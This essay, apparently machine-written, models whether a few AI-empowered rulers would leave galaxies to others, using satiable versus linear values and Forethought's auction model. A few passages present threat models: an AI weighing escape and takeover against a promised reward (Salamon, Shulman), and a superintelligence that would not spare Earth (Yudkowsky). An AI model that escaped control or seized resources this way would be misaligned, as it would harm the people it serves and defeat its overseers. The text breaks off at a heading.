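# Whether a handful of AI-empowered rulers would leave cosmic resources to others

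## The question, and what it means for values to be satiable

Advanced AI could lead to extreme power concentration, in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Unlike past dictators, these rulers would hardly need anyone else's labour or loyalty, because AI systems would do the work and the fighting. Their decisions would also extend much further, to cosmic resources, meaning the matter and energy of every galaxy that a civilization starting on Earth could reach. One decision would be how much of these resources to leave to outsiders (everyone who is not a ruler, including people and other minds that do not yet exist).

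*Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes several routes to such a world. A small group might use AI to seize control of a government or an army, grow so rich that existing institutions stop mattering, or keep other people from understanding events well enough to organise against it. In the profile's hypothetical example, the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-seat council. The leading company holds three seats and supplies the council's AI advisers, and within a few years its executives could dictate terms to other nations. The leader in AI might also be the first to reach resources beyond Earth and, if it can defend them, might keep them indefinitely, though 80,000 Hours is unsure that this first-mover advantage exists. Such a regime could last a very long time, because people whose labour nobody needs cannot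 usefully strike, AI systems could keep carrying out a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death, and a global regime has no foreign enemies.

Suppose all this has happened, the rulers share power without war, and the arrangement lasts. Would outsiders be better off with several rulers than with one?

One argument for expecting AI-empowered rulers to leave resources to others is that a group of several rulers is more likely than a lone ruler to include an altruist, someone who would spend most of a vast share on the good of others. The rest may be easily satisfied and let that person have whatever they do not use. An informal version of the argument, common in online discussion, assumes less. In this version, AI will bring more wealth than anyone can picture, and some people who are at least slightly altruistic will probably end up with a good part of it. They would rather give up a tiny fraction,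 which might be a millionth of one fortune, than watch the largest humanitarian catastrophe in history. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to believe either that the people at the top would be almost entirely callous or that something would block the gift.

The opposing argument is that some people always want more. A ruler who prefers a hundred billion galaxies to ninety-nine billion has a use for whatever the satisfied rulers leave, and will take it if nothing prevents that. If all the rulers are like this, they will divide everything among themselves, whether there are three of them or three hundred. The "more than zero" premise also applies to cruelty. Some people are at least slightly cruel, and with so much wealth, a slight desire to dominate others could have as much effect as a slight desire to help them.

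The two sides can agree on how kind the rulers are likely to be and still disagree about the outcome, because it also depends heavily on how much the rulers want.

### Satiable and linear values

Let x be the quantity of resources that a ruler controls, and u how good the ruler judges the result to be. In the simplest case of satiable values, the ruler wants some amount T and no more:

u = min(x, T)

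Utility climbs with x until x reaches T, and after that it stays flat. A ruler with linear values has instead

u = x

so that twice the resources are twice as good, at any scale. T need not be modest by ordinary standards. It could cover a palace, a continent or the whole Milky Way and still be a negligible part of what is out there. The sharp corner at T is a simplification too. Any curve that flattens early enough will do, as long as a small part of cosmic resources brings the ruler nearly all the satisfaction on offer. (Real people may well hold values of both kinds at once.)

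A bet shows how differently these two rulers treat risk. Each already holds the whole world, W, and is offered double or nothing, with probability p of winning. The linear ruler values accepting at 2pW and declining at W, and so accepts whenever p exceeds one half, even if it is only 51 percent. A ruler whose T is no larger than W gets T for certain by declining and only pT on average by accepting, and so refuses whenever p is less than one. A ruler whose T is between W and 2W accepts once p exceeds W/T.

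Salamon made the same point about machines in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman. Her example is an AI that values copies of a particular genome, up to n copies. If n is small, the AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of all of it, because a trillionth has room for n copies. If n is as large as the universe can hold, the gamble yields on average a hundred billion times as many copies as the guarantee.

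Most people seem to be cautious in this way about their own lives. Salamon mentions that the writer Posner asked whether people would rather have a happy life in the United States for certain or a 10 per cent chance of a superhuman existence lasting a googol years. Apparently most people choose the certain life. Salamon would take the gamble, though she expects that nearly anyone would refuse it if the chance were one in 10^20. This is a second-hand report about a hypothetical choice, so it is weak evidence about rulers. It also concerns only a person's own lifespan, and someone content with eighty good years could still want their religion, nation or family line to spread across the universe.

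Whether a ruler's values are linear or satiable does not determine whether the ruler is selfish or generous. Standard utilitarianism is linear. As Bostrom (2014) points out in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, it gives one more happy mind the same value whether ten such minds already exist or ten billion. An altruistic ruler with this outlook would also want every galaxy, to fill it with good lives. The ruler outsiders have to fear is the expansionist, who has linear values for ends that do outsiders no good, such as copies of himself or monuments. An easily satisfied ruler has satiable values and no strong wish about the rest. Once x passes T, such a ruler is equally content if the remaining galaxies go to outsiders, go to an expansionist or stay empty. Outsiders get nothing from this indifference unless somebody acts on their behalf. Forethought's *The value of moral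 diversity* builds a model on these three types, which it calls bodhisattvas, rivals and easygoers.

### From the goals of one AI to a group of rulers

The idea of satiable values entered this debate as a way to make AI less dangerous. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any AI system would try to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, replied that this drive need not lead to conflict when an AI has a fair but uncertain chance of overpowering humanity. Whether the AI attacks depends on how much it prefers victory to cooperation and on how bad defeat would be for it. If people can satiate its demands with few resources, it has little more to gain from victory.

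Salamon gives the example of an AI that has an 80 per cent chance of escaping and taking over the universe, and a 20 per cent chance that its makers catch it and shut it down. If it cooperates instead, it gets a modest reward. The AI tries to escape if its values are linear, but if they are satiable and the reward covers T, the amount that satiates them, it cooperates, because an 80 per cent chance of T is worth less than a certain T. The deal works only if the AI trusts its makers to deliver the reward, and Salamon lists human promise-keeping as the scheme's first limitation.

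In a paper by Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, by contrast, humanity has the satiable values and the AI has the astronomical resources. He wanted a fallback in case nobody can specify the right goal for a superintelligent AI. One of his suggestions was "utility diversification", which means giving the AI a mixture of several plausible goals instead of just one. He argued that if human values are satiable and the resources are astronomical, it may be more important for the AI to give human values some weight than to give them all the weight.

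Suppose, for illustration, that human values are 95 per cent satisfied once 1 per cent of cosmic resources serves them. One design has an even chance of devoting everything or nothing to human values. Another has a 90 per cent chance of devoting 1 per cent, and otherwise devotes nothing. On average, the first design achieves 50 per cent of what humans want, and the second about 86 per cent. But if human values are linear in resources, the first still achieves 50 per cent and the second only 0.9 per cent. The case for diversification therefore depends entirely on how the satisfaction of human values changes with the resources devoted to them.

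Bostrom's own example is stranger. He imagines an AI that wants paperclips and controls 10^11 galaxies, a hundred billion of them. Its designers have also given it a small second goal: that AIs elsewhere in the universe perform a trivial favour for it. Leaving out a negligible term, its utility is

U = U₁(1 + γU₂)

where U₁ stands for paperclips, U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that do the favour, and γ, the weight on the second goal, is 0.1. Alien AIs can predict all this, and so can earn influence over the paperclip maker by doing the favour. Bostrom calculates that it would give up as many as 10^9 galaxies to raise U₂ by one percentage point. Then he cuts this down three times. The aliens capture only 1 per cent of the gain, only 1 per cent of them care about humans at all, and within that group human-friendly values have only 1 per cent of the say. A thousand galaxies remain for humanity.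 (His formula actually gives 10^8 galaxies at the first step, and so a hundred at the end.) Either way, humans get at least a hundred galaxies from an AI that has no interest in them. In Bostrom's phrase, "a little motivation would go a long way".

The argument for several rulers has the same form. A lone ruler is like an AI with a single goal, which may turn out to be the wrong one, and a group of rulers is like an AI with a mixture of goals. If outsiders' needs are satiable, one well-disposed ruler with a small share of the resources can meet nearly all of them, so it matters little what the other rulers do with the rest.

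The analogy is weaker in two places. First, Bostrom requires every goal in his mixture to be neutral at worst, with nothing plausibly evil among them, so the designers risk only diluting the good goals. Designers can choose which goals to include, but nobody vets rulers, and a cruel one does harm beyond dilution. Second, an AI with mixed goals is a single agent, and each goal keeps the weight its designers gave it. Rulers are separate people, so an altruist's small share helps outsiders only as long as the altruist can keep it.

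Bostrom thinks the case for diversification is weaker for values that are not satiable, but two reasons for it remain. One is a rough idea of fairness between parties, and the other is that one physical structure can sometimes serve two goals. Suppose that only duck-like things have value, and nobody knows whether "duck-like" means walking like a duck or quacking like one. Building things that do both may take only slightly more resources than building things that do one. Values like these are resource-compatible, meaning that the same resources can satisfy them almost fully at once. Rulers who hold such values have much less to fight over.

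### Two standards for leaving enough

How much the rulers would have to leave to others depends on whether the standard is that everyone now alive can live in great comfort or that most of the good that cosmic resources could bring about is realised. The second standard requires so much more that a division can easily meet the first and still lose almost all of that good.

Shulman and Bostrom (2020) give the clearest illustration in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They expect that digital minds could get far more well-being out of a given quantity of resources than humans can. Such minds could run thousands of times faster than a brain, cost less to keep and multiply as fast as someone can build the hardware. They compare three policies: humans get everything, digital minds get everything, or digital minds get 99.99 per cent and humans get 0.01 per cent. To a utilitarian who adds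 up all well-being, the third policy is about 99.99 per cent as good as the second. They suggest that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may also be more than 90 per cent as desirable as the first. The 90 per cent figure is a judgement they do not derive, but the scale makes it believable. Of 10^11 galaxies, 0.01 per cent is ten million, or about one galaxy for every eight hundred people now alive.

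In that compromise, the large share goes to minds that can enjoy it. If expansionist rulers took that share instead and left the same 0.01 per cent to outsiders, people now alive would do just as well as before. But the total good would fall to roughly a ten-thousandth of what was possible, because only the rulers would benefit from the other 99.99 per cent.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, list three minimum shares for humanity, and regard the case for each as weaker than for the one before. Everybody should have at least a fantastically good life, everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the accessible universe, and humanity as it exists today should control a significant fraction of the whole, such as 10 per cent. With 10^11 galaxies of a hundred billion stars each, a quadrillionth is ten million stars. Giving that much to each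 of eight billion people would take less than a thousandth of one per cent of the total. An easily satisfied ruler would not notice the loss, and even an expansionist would lose very little. An expansionist would lose far more under the third demand, because it would take about a tenth of everything they value.

The informal argument about people who are more than zero altruistic therefore needs very little to go right if the standard is comfort. A ruler who gives up a millionth of a share of this size gives away tens of thousands of galaxies, provided the other rulers allow it. But the same gift hardly changes the total good, so by that standard the argument would need a ruler who uses most of a large share altruistically. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction, granting that most people might live better than today's richest if the powerful allowed it, but still worrying that the world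 would miss out on really good futures.

Some philosophers would reject the second standard. On a strict "person-affecting" view, morality is about making existing people happy and gives no reason to create happy new ones, so galaxies without good lives in them are no loss. Shulman and Bostrom reply that this view would also leave us with no moral reason to limit climate change for future generations, and they expect most people to reject it for that reason. Milder versions, which give existing people extra weight but not all of it, are easier to accept. With billions of galaxies at stake, even a small weight on future lives is enough for the second standard to matter.

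## How the number of rulers changes the odds

Suppose that a fraction p of the people who could become rulers are altruists, and that each of n rulers is an independent random draw from those people. A given ruler is not an altruist with probability 1 − p. None of the n is an altruist with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one altruist is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If one person in twenty is an altruist, the chance that at least one ruler is one is 5 per cent for a lone ruler, 22.6 per cent for five rulers and 40.1 per cent for ten. The first few extra rulers each add almost 5 percentage points, but later ones add less because the group is more likely to include an altruist already.

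In a small group, the share of people who are altruists (p) matters much more than the number of rulers (n). If a quarter of people are altruists, five rulers have a 76 per cent chance of including at least one. If one person in a million is an altruist, the chance is 0.0005 per cent, and it would take almost 700,000 rulers to raise it to 50 per cent.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and the philosopher William MacAskill, uses this reasoning to argue against concentrated power, because the right moral views are less likely to have a supporter among the powerful if there are only a few of them. When MacAskill and Moorhouse summarised the essay on an online forum in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a reader called OscarD pointed out that the argument has a gap. A small random group is more likely to contain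 no altruists, but it is also more likely to contain an unusually high proportion of them. If p is 5 per cent, a lone ruler will be an altruist, with all the power, one time in twenty. With ten rulers, altruists almost never hold all the power, but they often hold a tenth of it. On average, they hold 5 per cent of the power in both cases.

So a small group is worse only if the first share of power held by altruists does more good than later shares, for instance if 10 per cent of power does less than ten times as much good as 1 per cent. MacAskill agreed that this was the argument they had meant. The argument clearly holds if the aim is comfort for everyone now alive, because that takes so few resources. If the aim is to achieve most of the good that cosmic resources could bring about, the argument needs another reason, such as that altruists could take resources their fellow rulers do not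 want.

### An auction for distant galaxies

The model in *The value of moral diversity*, which Forethought credits to MacAskill, describes how altruists could do that. AI has advanced very rapidly, and the resources of space are up for auction among the people who hold power. Easily satisfied rulers want something like a Milky Way full of flourishing humans, so they bid up prices there and in the nearest galaxies. Further out, only altruists and expansionists bid, and prices stay low. Almost all galaxies are far away, so these two types end up with almost everything. If there are B altruists and R expansionists, with equal wealth on average, the altruists' share is

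B/(B + R)

Take ten rulers, of whom eight are easily satisfied, one is an altruist and one is an expansionist. The altruist starts with a tenth of the power and ends with about half the cosmos. (If the expansionist were twice as rich, the altruist would get a third.)

Forethought treats the altruists' share as the value of the whole future, so it assigns no value to a galaxy that an expansionist owns or that nobody buys. This is harsh on some expansionists, since the category includes people who want space left untouched and people who want to fill it with flourishing minds but have a different idea of what flourishing is. Outsiders might do quite well under the second group.

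In Forethought's main example, 1 person in 10,000 is an altruist and 1 in 10,000 is an expansionist. When the group of rulers is so small that it probably contains neither, each added ruler is another chance to include an altruist, so the expected value rises almost in proportion to the number of rulers. Once the group is large enough to contain several of each, altruists get about half of the resources on average. Adding more rulers then makes the result more predictable but doesn't improve the average.

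The rate of 1 in 10,000 falls within a very wide range. Forethought estimates that between 0.1 and 50 per cent of people are committed enough to spend most of their resources on doing the most good. Of these, 10 to 50 per cent would reflect on their values in the right way, and of those, 1 to 100 per cent have the right moral intuitions to start from. Multiplying these figures gives a range from 1 person in a million to 1 in 4. None of the figures is based on data, and Forethought calls the estimate very rough. The standard is also demanding enough to exclude somebody who would happily give a millionth of their galaxies to the poor and keep the rest.

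Forethought thinks expansionists may be about as rare as altruists, because both need an unusual interest in vast resources and distant places. If the two rates are within a factor of ten to a thousand of each other, each tenfold increase in the number of rulers adds about the same amount of expected value, until it levels off at about 10^5 to 10^6 rulers.

The chance of including an altruist rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of rulers because the rate of altruists is unknown. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million. Ten rulers then have a 13 per cent chance of including at least one altruist, a hundred have 29 per cent, a thousand 46 per cent, ten thousand 62 per cent, a hundred thousand 79 per cent and a million 94 per cent. Each tenfold increase makes the group large enough to be likely to include an altruist at one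 more of the possible rates. Beyond a million, adding rulers raises the chance only slightly because the group is already likely to include an altruist at any of these rates.

If expansionists are much more common than altruists, the odds level off at a smaller number of rulers, about one divided by the fraction who are expansionists. Forethought doesn't expect much from a few dedicated altruists when more than a tenth of rulers are expansionists.

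After adding other costs and benefits of diversity, Forethought puts the best number of rulers at roughly 10^4 to 10^6. It suspects the true figure is higher, because the models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of person who tends to seize it. It concludes that preventing coups by small groups is more important than preventing broader forms of concentration, such as rising wealth inequality. The model is discouraging for a handful of rulers, since ten people who seize power are five tenfold steps short of a million wealthy owners.

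### The altruists' share in a small group

At the rates in the main example, both types are so rare that a group of five will almost always contain neither. A general formula shows what happens at other rates. The formula and the calculations based on it in the rest of this section are original to this report.

Let r be the rate of expansionists, so that a ruler is easily satisfied with probability 1 − p − r. All n rulers are easily satisfied with probability (1 − p − r)^n, and then there is no altruist to buy the distant galaxies. Otherwise at least one ruler wants them. Each ruler who does is an altruist with probability p/(p + r), so this is also the share that altruists get on average. Their expected share of everything is therefore

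p/(p + r) × [1 − (1 − p − r)^n]

This holds under open claims, a rule that lets one ruler take or cheaply buy whatever another does not want. The table gives the expected share at several rates.

| Altruists (p) | Expansionists (r) | 1 ruler | 5 rulers | 10 rulers | Very many rulers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 20.5% | 32.6% | 50% |
| 5% | 50% | 5% | 8.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 5% | 95% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
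| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.1% |

With one ruler, the expected share is always p, because a lone altruist takes everything and any other lone ruler leaves nothing to altruists. All the improvement in the later columns comes from galaxies that easily satisfied rulers do not want. In the first row, nine rulers in ten are easily satisfied, so an altruist among the rulers can expect to gain a great deal, and going from one ruler to five quadruples the expected share. In the third row, no rulers are easily satisfied. Adding rulers does not change the expected proportion of altruists to expansionists, so the expected share stays at 5 per cent for any n.

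The third row shows the opposing argument in numbers. But even a smaller share of expansionists than in that row weakens the case for several rulers. If half of rulers are expansionists, five rulers do less than twice as well as one, and adding more gains almost nothing.

The last row relies on a guess in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that if 1 in N people are altruists, then something like 10 in N of the people with roughly linear values are. If every altruist has linear values, this implies that about a tenth of all people have linear values. With p at 5 per cent, half of that tenth are altruists and half are expansionists, as in the first row. With p at 1 in 10,000, nearly all of the tenth are expansionists. The last two rows show that the extra expansionists make little difference to a group of five, which would probably have no altruist anyway. But they lower the ceiling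 for a large group from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent, so even a million rulers would leave altruists with a tiny share. In this auction, the advantage of a large number of rulers depends on expansionists being rare, and so does much of the advantage of five rulers over one. Forethought has a separate argument for large numbers where expansionists are common, which relies on the rulers agreeing to pay jointly for things they all value a little.

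### Where the surplus goes

So far, unclaimed galaxies have counted as lost. That fits the view that only an altruist's projects have value, but it is an odd way to measure how much reaches outsiders, because a lone ruler who wants only a palace and a continent might let everyone else have the rest.

Let g be the fraction of the surplus that reaches outsiders when every ruler is easily satisfied. If the rulers fence it off or forget about it, g is 0. If they let outsiders settle it, g is close to 1. Write s for p/(p + r), the altruists' average share when somebody does want the distant galaxies. Counting whatever altruists hold as reaching others, the expected amount that does so under open claims is

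s + (g − s) × (1 − p − r)^n

The last factor shrinks as n grows, so extra rulers help if g is smaller than s and do harm if g is larger. In the first case, one of them may be an altruist who uses galaxies that would otherwise go unused. In the second, one may be an expansionist who takes galaxies that outsiders would otherwise have had.

With p and r both at 5 per cent and g at 1, outsiders can expect 95 per cent of everything from a lone ruler, who fails them only if he is an expansionist. They can expect 79.5 per cent from five rulers and 67.4 per cent from ten. With the same p and r but g at 0, the expected shares for altruists were 5, 20.5 and 32.6 per cent. Several rulers are therefore much better than one if the surplus would otherwise be wasted, but clearly worse if it would otherwise go to outsiders.

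When both types are very rare, the expected amount that reaches others depends almost entirely on g. If each type is 1 in 10,000, five rulers are almost certainly all easily satisfied. The expected amount is then 0.05 per cent if they leave the surplus idle and 99.95 per cent if they let outsiders have it. Adding or removing four rulers changes the amount far less.

Whether outsiders would put the surplus to good use is a separate matter. Suppose they include altruists and expansionists in the same proportions as the rulers do, and hold an auction of their own. Altruists among them would then buy a fraction s of the surplus. Measured by how much altruists end up controlling, g is equal to s, the second term of the formula disappears, and the answer is s for any number of rulers. With equal rates that means half the cosmos on average, from one ruler or from a million. An easily satisfied dictator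 who opens the galaxies to everybody does as well by this standard as a world in which everybody shared power from the start. (This assumes that rulers are a fair sample of humanity, which they may well not be.)

For the comfort of people now alive, the average amount outsiders get matters less than the chance that they get anything. Under open claims, outsiders get nothing if the group includes an expansionist and no altruist. With g at 1 and both rates at 5 per cent, the chance that they get something is 95 per cent with one ruler and 81.7 per cent with five. It falls to a low of 74 per cent at thirteen rulers, then rises. It falls at first because adding rulers makes an expansionist more likely while the group is still too small to count on an altruist. It rises later because a large group is likely to include an altruist, who can keep some galaxies away from the expansionists.

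The picture changes under protected shares, a rule under which each ruler owns a fixed part of the resources that the others cannot take. Say that each of n rulers owns one nth, and that both altruists and easily satisfied rulers let outsiders have what they do not need. Each share is lost to outsiders with probability r. The expected total that they receive is 1 − r, however many rulers there are, and the chance that at least one ruler gives them something is

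1 − r^n

With r at 50 per cent, the expected amount left to others is half of everything, whether there is one ruler or five. But moving from one ruler to five raises the chance that others get something from 50 per cent to 96.9 per cent, and lowers the chance that they get nearly everything from 50 per cent to 3.1 per cent. Even one share in five would be about twenty billion galaxies, ample for everyone now alive. Somebody who cares mainly about living people should therefore prefer five rulers, while somebody who values each galaxy equally should be indifferent.

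Even if 95 per cent of rulers are expansionists, going from one ruler to five under protected shares raises the chance that outsiders get something from 5 per cent to 22.6 per cent. Open claims would do equally well here, because there are no easily satisfied rulers whose surplus others could take. The two rules differ most in mixed groups. If half the rulers are expansionist, 5 per cent are altruistic and the rest are willing to give, five rulers leave outsiders an average of 50 per cent of resources under protected shares, but only 10.8 per cent under open claims. The choice of rule therefore matters at least as much as the number of rulers.

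### A ruler who would destroy everything

Having more rulers also raises the chance that one of them is terrible. Forethought adds a fourth type to its model, the destroyer, whose presence reduces the value of the future to zero. A destroyer could set off vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A destroyer could also start a race into space so frantic that it uses up most of the resources at stake. Some might want such a result for its own sake, such as Forethought's imagined "locusts", people who value expanding through space as fast as possible. Or a reckless ruler might threaten vacuum decay to extort concessions, and then carry out the threat.

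Forethought thinks it rather unlikely that one person could do this. The most plausible case is a destroyer who has already left for deep space and works in secret. The other rulers could guard against that by demanding verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. Forethought puts the rate of destroyers between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, which it calls a wild guess. When the model includes destroyers, adding rulers helps up to about 10,000 and makes things worse beyond that. A small group probably has no altruist, so by Forethought's accounting it has little to lose. A group of tens of thousands probably already has one, so each newcomer mostly adds the risk of a destroyer.

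If d is the rate of destroyers, the altruists' expected share becomes

p/(p + r) × [(1 − d)^n − (1 − p − r − d)^n]

The first power is the chance that there are no destroyers, and the second is the chance that all the rulers are easily satisfied. If altruists and expansionists are each 1 in 10,000, the best number of rulers is about 5,500 at the highest rate of destroyers in Forethought's range and about 50,000 at the lowest. Forethought's figure of 10^4 falls between the two. The best number of rulers changes by a factor of only about nine, even though the rate of destroyers changes by a factor of 10,000.

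The best number of rulers is much more sensitive to what counts as success. Forethought's accounting gives no value to a world without altruists, so it counts destroying such a world as no loss, though the people living there would count it as one. Suppose instead that success means outsiders get something and nobody destroys the world. Assume also that shares are protected, half the rulers are expansionist, and all the others are willing to give except for the rare destroyer. The chance of success is then (1 − d)^n − r^n, where n is the number of rulers, d is the proportion who are destroyers and r is the proportion who are expansionist. It peaks at thirteen rulers if destroyers are 1 in 10,000, and at twenty-six if they are 1 in 100 million. A dozen or so rulers make it nearly certain that somebody will give, and more add little benefit and some danger. On these guesses, a group of five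 has at most a 0.05 per cent chance of including a destroyer.

Cruelty requires no exotic physics and may be more common. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's forum discussion, OscarD argued that a little power in good hands can achieve a lot, and Moorhouse replied that the same could be true of bad hands. On views where good things soon reach a limit, bad things often do not, and the expected quantity of bad things could grow with the number of rulers much as the good does. If 1 person in 100 would use a protected share to torment others, the chance that at least one ruler does so is 1 per cent with one ruler and 4.9 per cent with five. The expected share of resources used for cruelty stays at 1 per cent, because each ruler's share is smaller. But anyone who thinks that even a small region of torment would spoil a good future has a reason to prefer fewer rulers, while the belief that a small refuge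 would redeem a bad future is a reason to prefer more.

### Rulers who resemble one another

The discussion so far treats rulers as separate draws from a large population, but people who take power together will probably have chosen each other or worked in the same place for years. Forethought's model assumes that rulers differ as much as two randomly selected living humans. Forethought considers this a major limitation and thinks it is worst for small groups. If employees of one AI laboratory seize control, they are likely to be close-knit and have similar backgrounds. A larger class of rulers, such as everyone who owns substantial capital, would be more varied.

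If all the rulers have identical values, they amount to a single draw, so any number of them does exactly as well as one. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that their values are identical and a 50 per cent chance that the draws are independent. With altruists and expansionists at 5 per cent each and idle surplus counted as lost, the expected altruist share for five rulers under open claims is halfway between 5 and 20.5 per cent, or about 12.7 per cent. That is slightly less than three independent rulers would give. Adding more such rulers helps less than it seems to, since even an enormous group would reach only 27.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if the draws were certain to be independent.

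Similarity among rulers helps outsiders where adding rulers would harm them. If easily satisfied rulers would let outsiders have the surplus, five independent rulers leave an expected 79.5 per cent under open claims, while a half-similar group leaves 87.3 per cent. The similar group is less likely to include one expansionist who takes what all the others would have given away. Under protected shares, similarity does not change the average, but it raises the risk that outsiders get nothing. If half of people are expansionist, the chance that outsiders get something from five rulers falls from 96.9 per cent when the rulers are independent to 73.4 per cent when they are half-similar.

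The members of a real group would seldom be identical. More often, a shared culture would raise or lower the odds of altruism for all of them together, so the average rate in an industry is a poor guide to the odds for five colleagues. Suppose a fifth of the staff at one of four equally large laboratories are altruists, and the other three have none. The overall rate is still 5 per cent. But five rulers from a single laboratory chosen at random have a 16.8 per cent chance of including an altruist, compared with 22.6 per cent for five people drawn from all four.

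For the same reason, the number of separate factions may matter more than the number of people. If ten rulers form two camps, and the members of each camp share the same values, they count as two draws. Their expected altruist share is then 9.5 per cent, compared with 32.6 per cent for ten independent rulers. In the nine-seat council that 80,000 Hours imagined, the leading company holds three seats. If those three people think alike and the other six are independent, the council counts as seven draws, and the expected share falls from 30.6 per cent to 26.1 per cent. That loss is modest, but it would be far larger if the company's AI advisers persuaded the other six members to adopt the company's values.

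## Why an expansionist ruler would claim everything

Having several rulers helps much less if expansionists are common, so it matters how a person could come to want a hundred billion galaxies.

To a ruler with linear values, the last galaxy is worth as much as the first, so he loses the same amount by giving one to outsiders whether he owns ten or ten billion. A ruler with satiable values loses less from each gift as his wealth grows, and eventually loses nothing, which is why giving up a millionth of a fortune sounds so easy. An expansionist who gave up a millionth of his resources would lose only a millionth of what he values, but he would get nothing in return, so the gift would still be a loss however rich he was.

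An expansionist ruler who needs nobody's labour or loyalty keeps claiming galaxies until he runs out or reaches those that another ruler holds. If every ruler in the group is an expansionist, they leave nothing for anyone else.

### Bernard Arnault's $77

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) makes this argument about AI systems. Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, was answering people who thought AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of the light if it left a gap to keep Earth lit. Yudkowsky argues that the AI would not accept this loss just because it is small, in the same way that Bernard Arnault, the French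 luxury-goods magnate with $170 billion, will not send you $77.18, the same fraction of his wealth, just because he can afford it.

Arnault could buy a $77 cookie, but so could someone with far less money, so his fortune explains very little about whether he would buy one. Keeping humanity alive would not take a large solar system either. A human body runs on about 100 watts, and eight billion bodies on 800 gigawatts, which is about 0.0005 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth. An AI that cared about people could supply this with a single planet, so having the whole Sun would not give an uncaring AI a reason to do it.

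Yudkowsky also doubts that humanity could buy the sunlight. The law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But it assumes that both countries continue to exist, and it does not show that trading with someone is more profitable than taking their land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but that work was often worth less than their feed. A human ruler might want a few things that only people can supply, such as company or sincere admiration. Outsiders could perhaps earn a comfortable living by supplying them, but hardly enough to buy a galaxy.

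The comparison only partly applies to human rulers. Yudkowsky assumes an AI that does not care about humans at all, whereas most people care at least a little. Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, about 0.1 per cent of his wealth, as a commenter on the essay calculated, so it would have been right to expect such a rich man to spare something for the less fortunate. According to another commenter, an earlier version used Bill Gates and addressed this objection directly by saying that Gates gives a lot of money away, but for his own purposes, and still won't send you any.

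Humanity's request would also differ from a stranger's request to Arnault for $77. Sending that much to everyone who might ask would take more than three times his fortune, so he has a good reason to refuse any one stranger. A ruler of galaxies could provide for every living person with a tiny fraction of his resources. Humanity would also be asking to keep its sunlight, which is easier to grant than a gift. Many people who ignore begging letters would never rob the senders. That scruple might protect Earth, but it would protect outsiders' claim to distant galaxies less, because nobody has those galaxies yet.

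So the Arnault comparison shows only that predicting whether a human ruler would refuse requires knowing something about what he wants, not just how wealthy he is.

### Wants that could use up galaxies

Some ordinary wants could become linear with the right technology. Forethought points out that a selfish person could value 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies for their own sake, or build ever more shrines to themselves, knowing that these benefit nobody else.

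Of these, a longer life probably has the widest appeal. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, ends with some people buying up other people's galaxies. A reply to it, *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* (2026), objects that the stakes are "lifespans, not mansions". The pleasure of extra floor space fades fast, but extra galaxies could extend their owner's life. One galaxy could keep a mind running for an extremely long time, and a thousand galaxies, with about a thousand times as much usable energy, could keep it running for about a thousand times as long.

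Most people's apparent refusal of Posner's gamble suggests that they don't value years linearly. But refusing to gamble for extra years is different from turning them down when they are free. Suppose a ruler's satisfaction grows only with the logarithm of what he owns. The hundred-billionth galaxy then adds about a hundred-billionth as much satisfaction as the second did. It still adds something, so he will take it unless he has some other use for it or somebody offers him a better deal. Only a ruler whose wants stop completely is indifferent to the rest. But the logarithmic ruler, unlike a linear one, would give up distant galaxies for almost nothing, and even a faint concern for outsiders might be enough to make him do so.

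An ideology can be just as hungry. A ruler who wants his religion practised, or his nation's way of life repeated, in as many places as possible has no obvious stopping point. Whether outsiders lose by this depends on the ideology, because a galaxy full of believers might also be full of people with good lives. (Even copies of the ruler are minds that could be happy. Forethought gives personal consumption of this kind a weak positive value, far below the best use of the resources.)

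Unlike the other wants, rivalry requires a second ruler. Forethought's example is someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a cosmic rival has. A lone ruler already has more than everybody else and can leave outsiders billions of galaxies without losing first place. But suppose there are two equal rulers who both want to be ahead, and each measures success by the gap between their holdings. A ruler who claims an empty galaxy widens the gap by one, and a ruler who lets the rival have it narrows the gap by one. Each therefore has a reason to claim galaxies that neither has any use for. Great wealth may not remove this motive. *Open Thread 415*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, allows that a neighbour's 20 per cent bigger moon might still bother some people in a world where everyone is rich.

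If some rulers become expansionist only when they have an equal to outdo, the proportion of expansionists depends on whether there is more than one ruler. In the earlier case of open claims, altruists and expansionists are each 5 per cent of people, and easily satisfied rulers let outsiders have the surplus. Outsiders' expected share under five rulers is then 79.5 per cent. If rivalry raises the proportion of expansionists to 25 per cent, that share drops to about 31 per cent, while the expected share under a lone ruler stays at 95 per cent.

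If two rivals each give up the same number of galaxies, the gap between them stays the same, so in principle they could give outsiders most of what they own without either losing rank. A ruler who wants copies of himself would lose by such a deal, because he would have room for fewer of them.

### The want that fades most slowly

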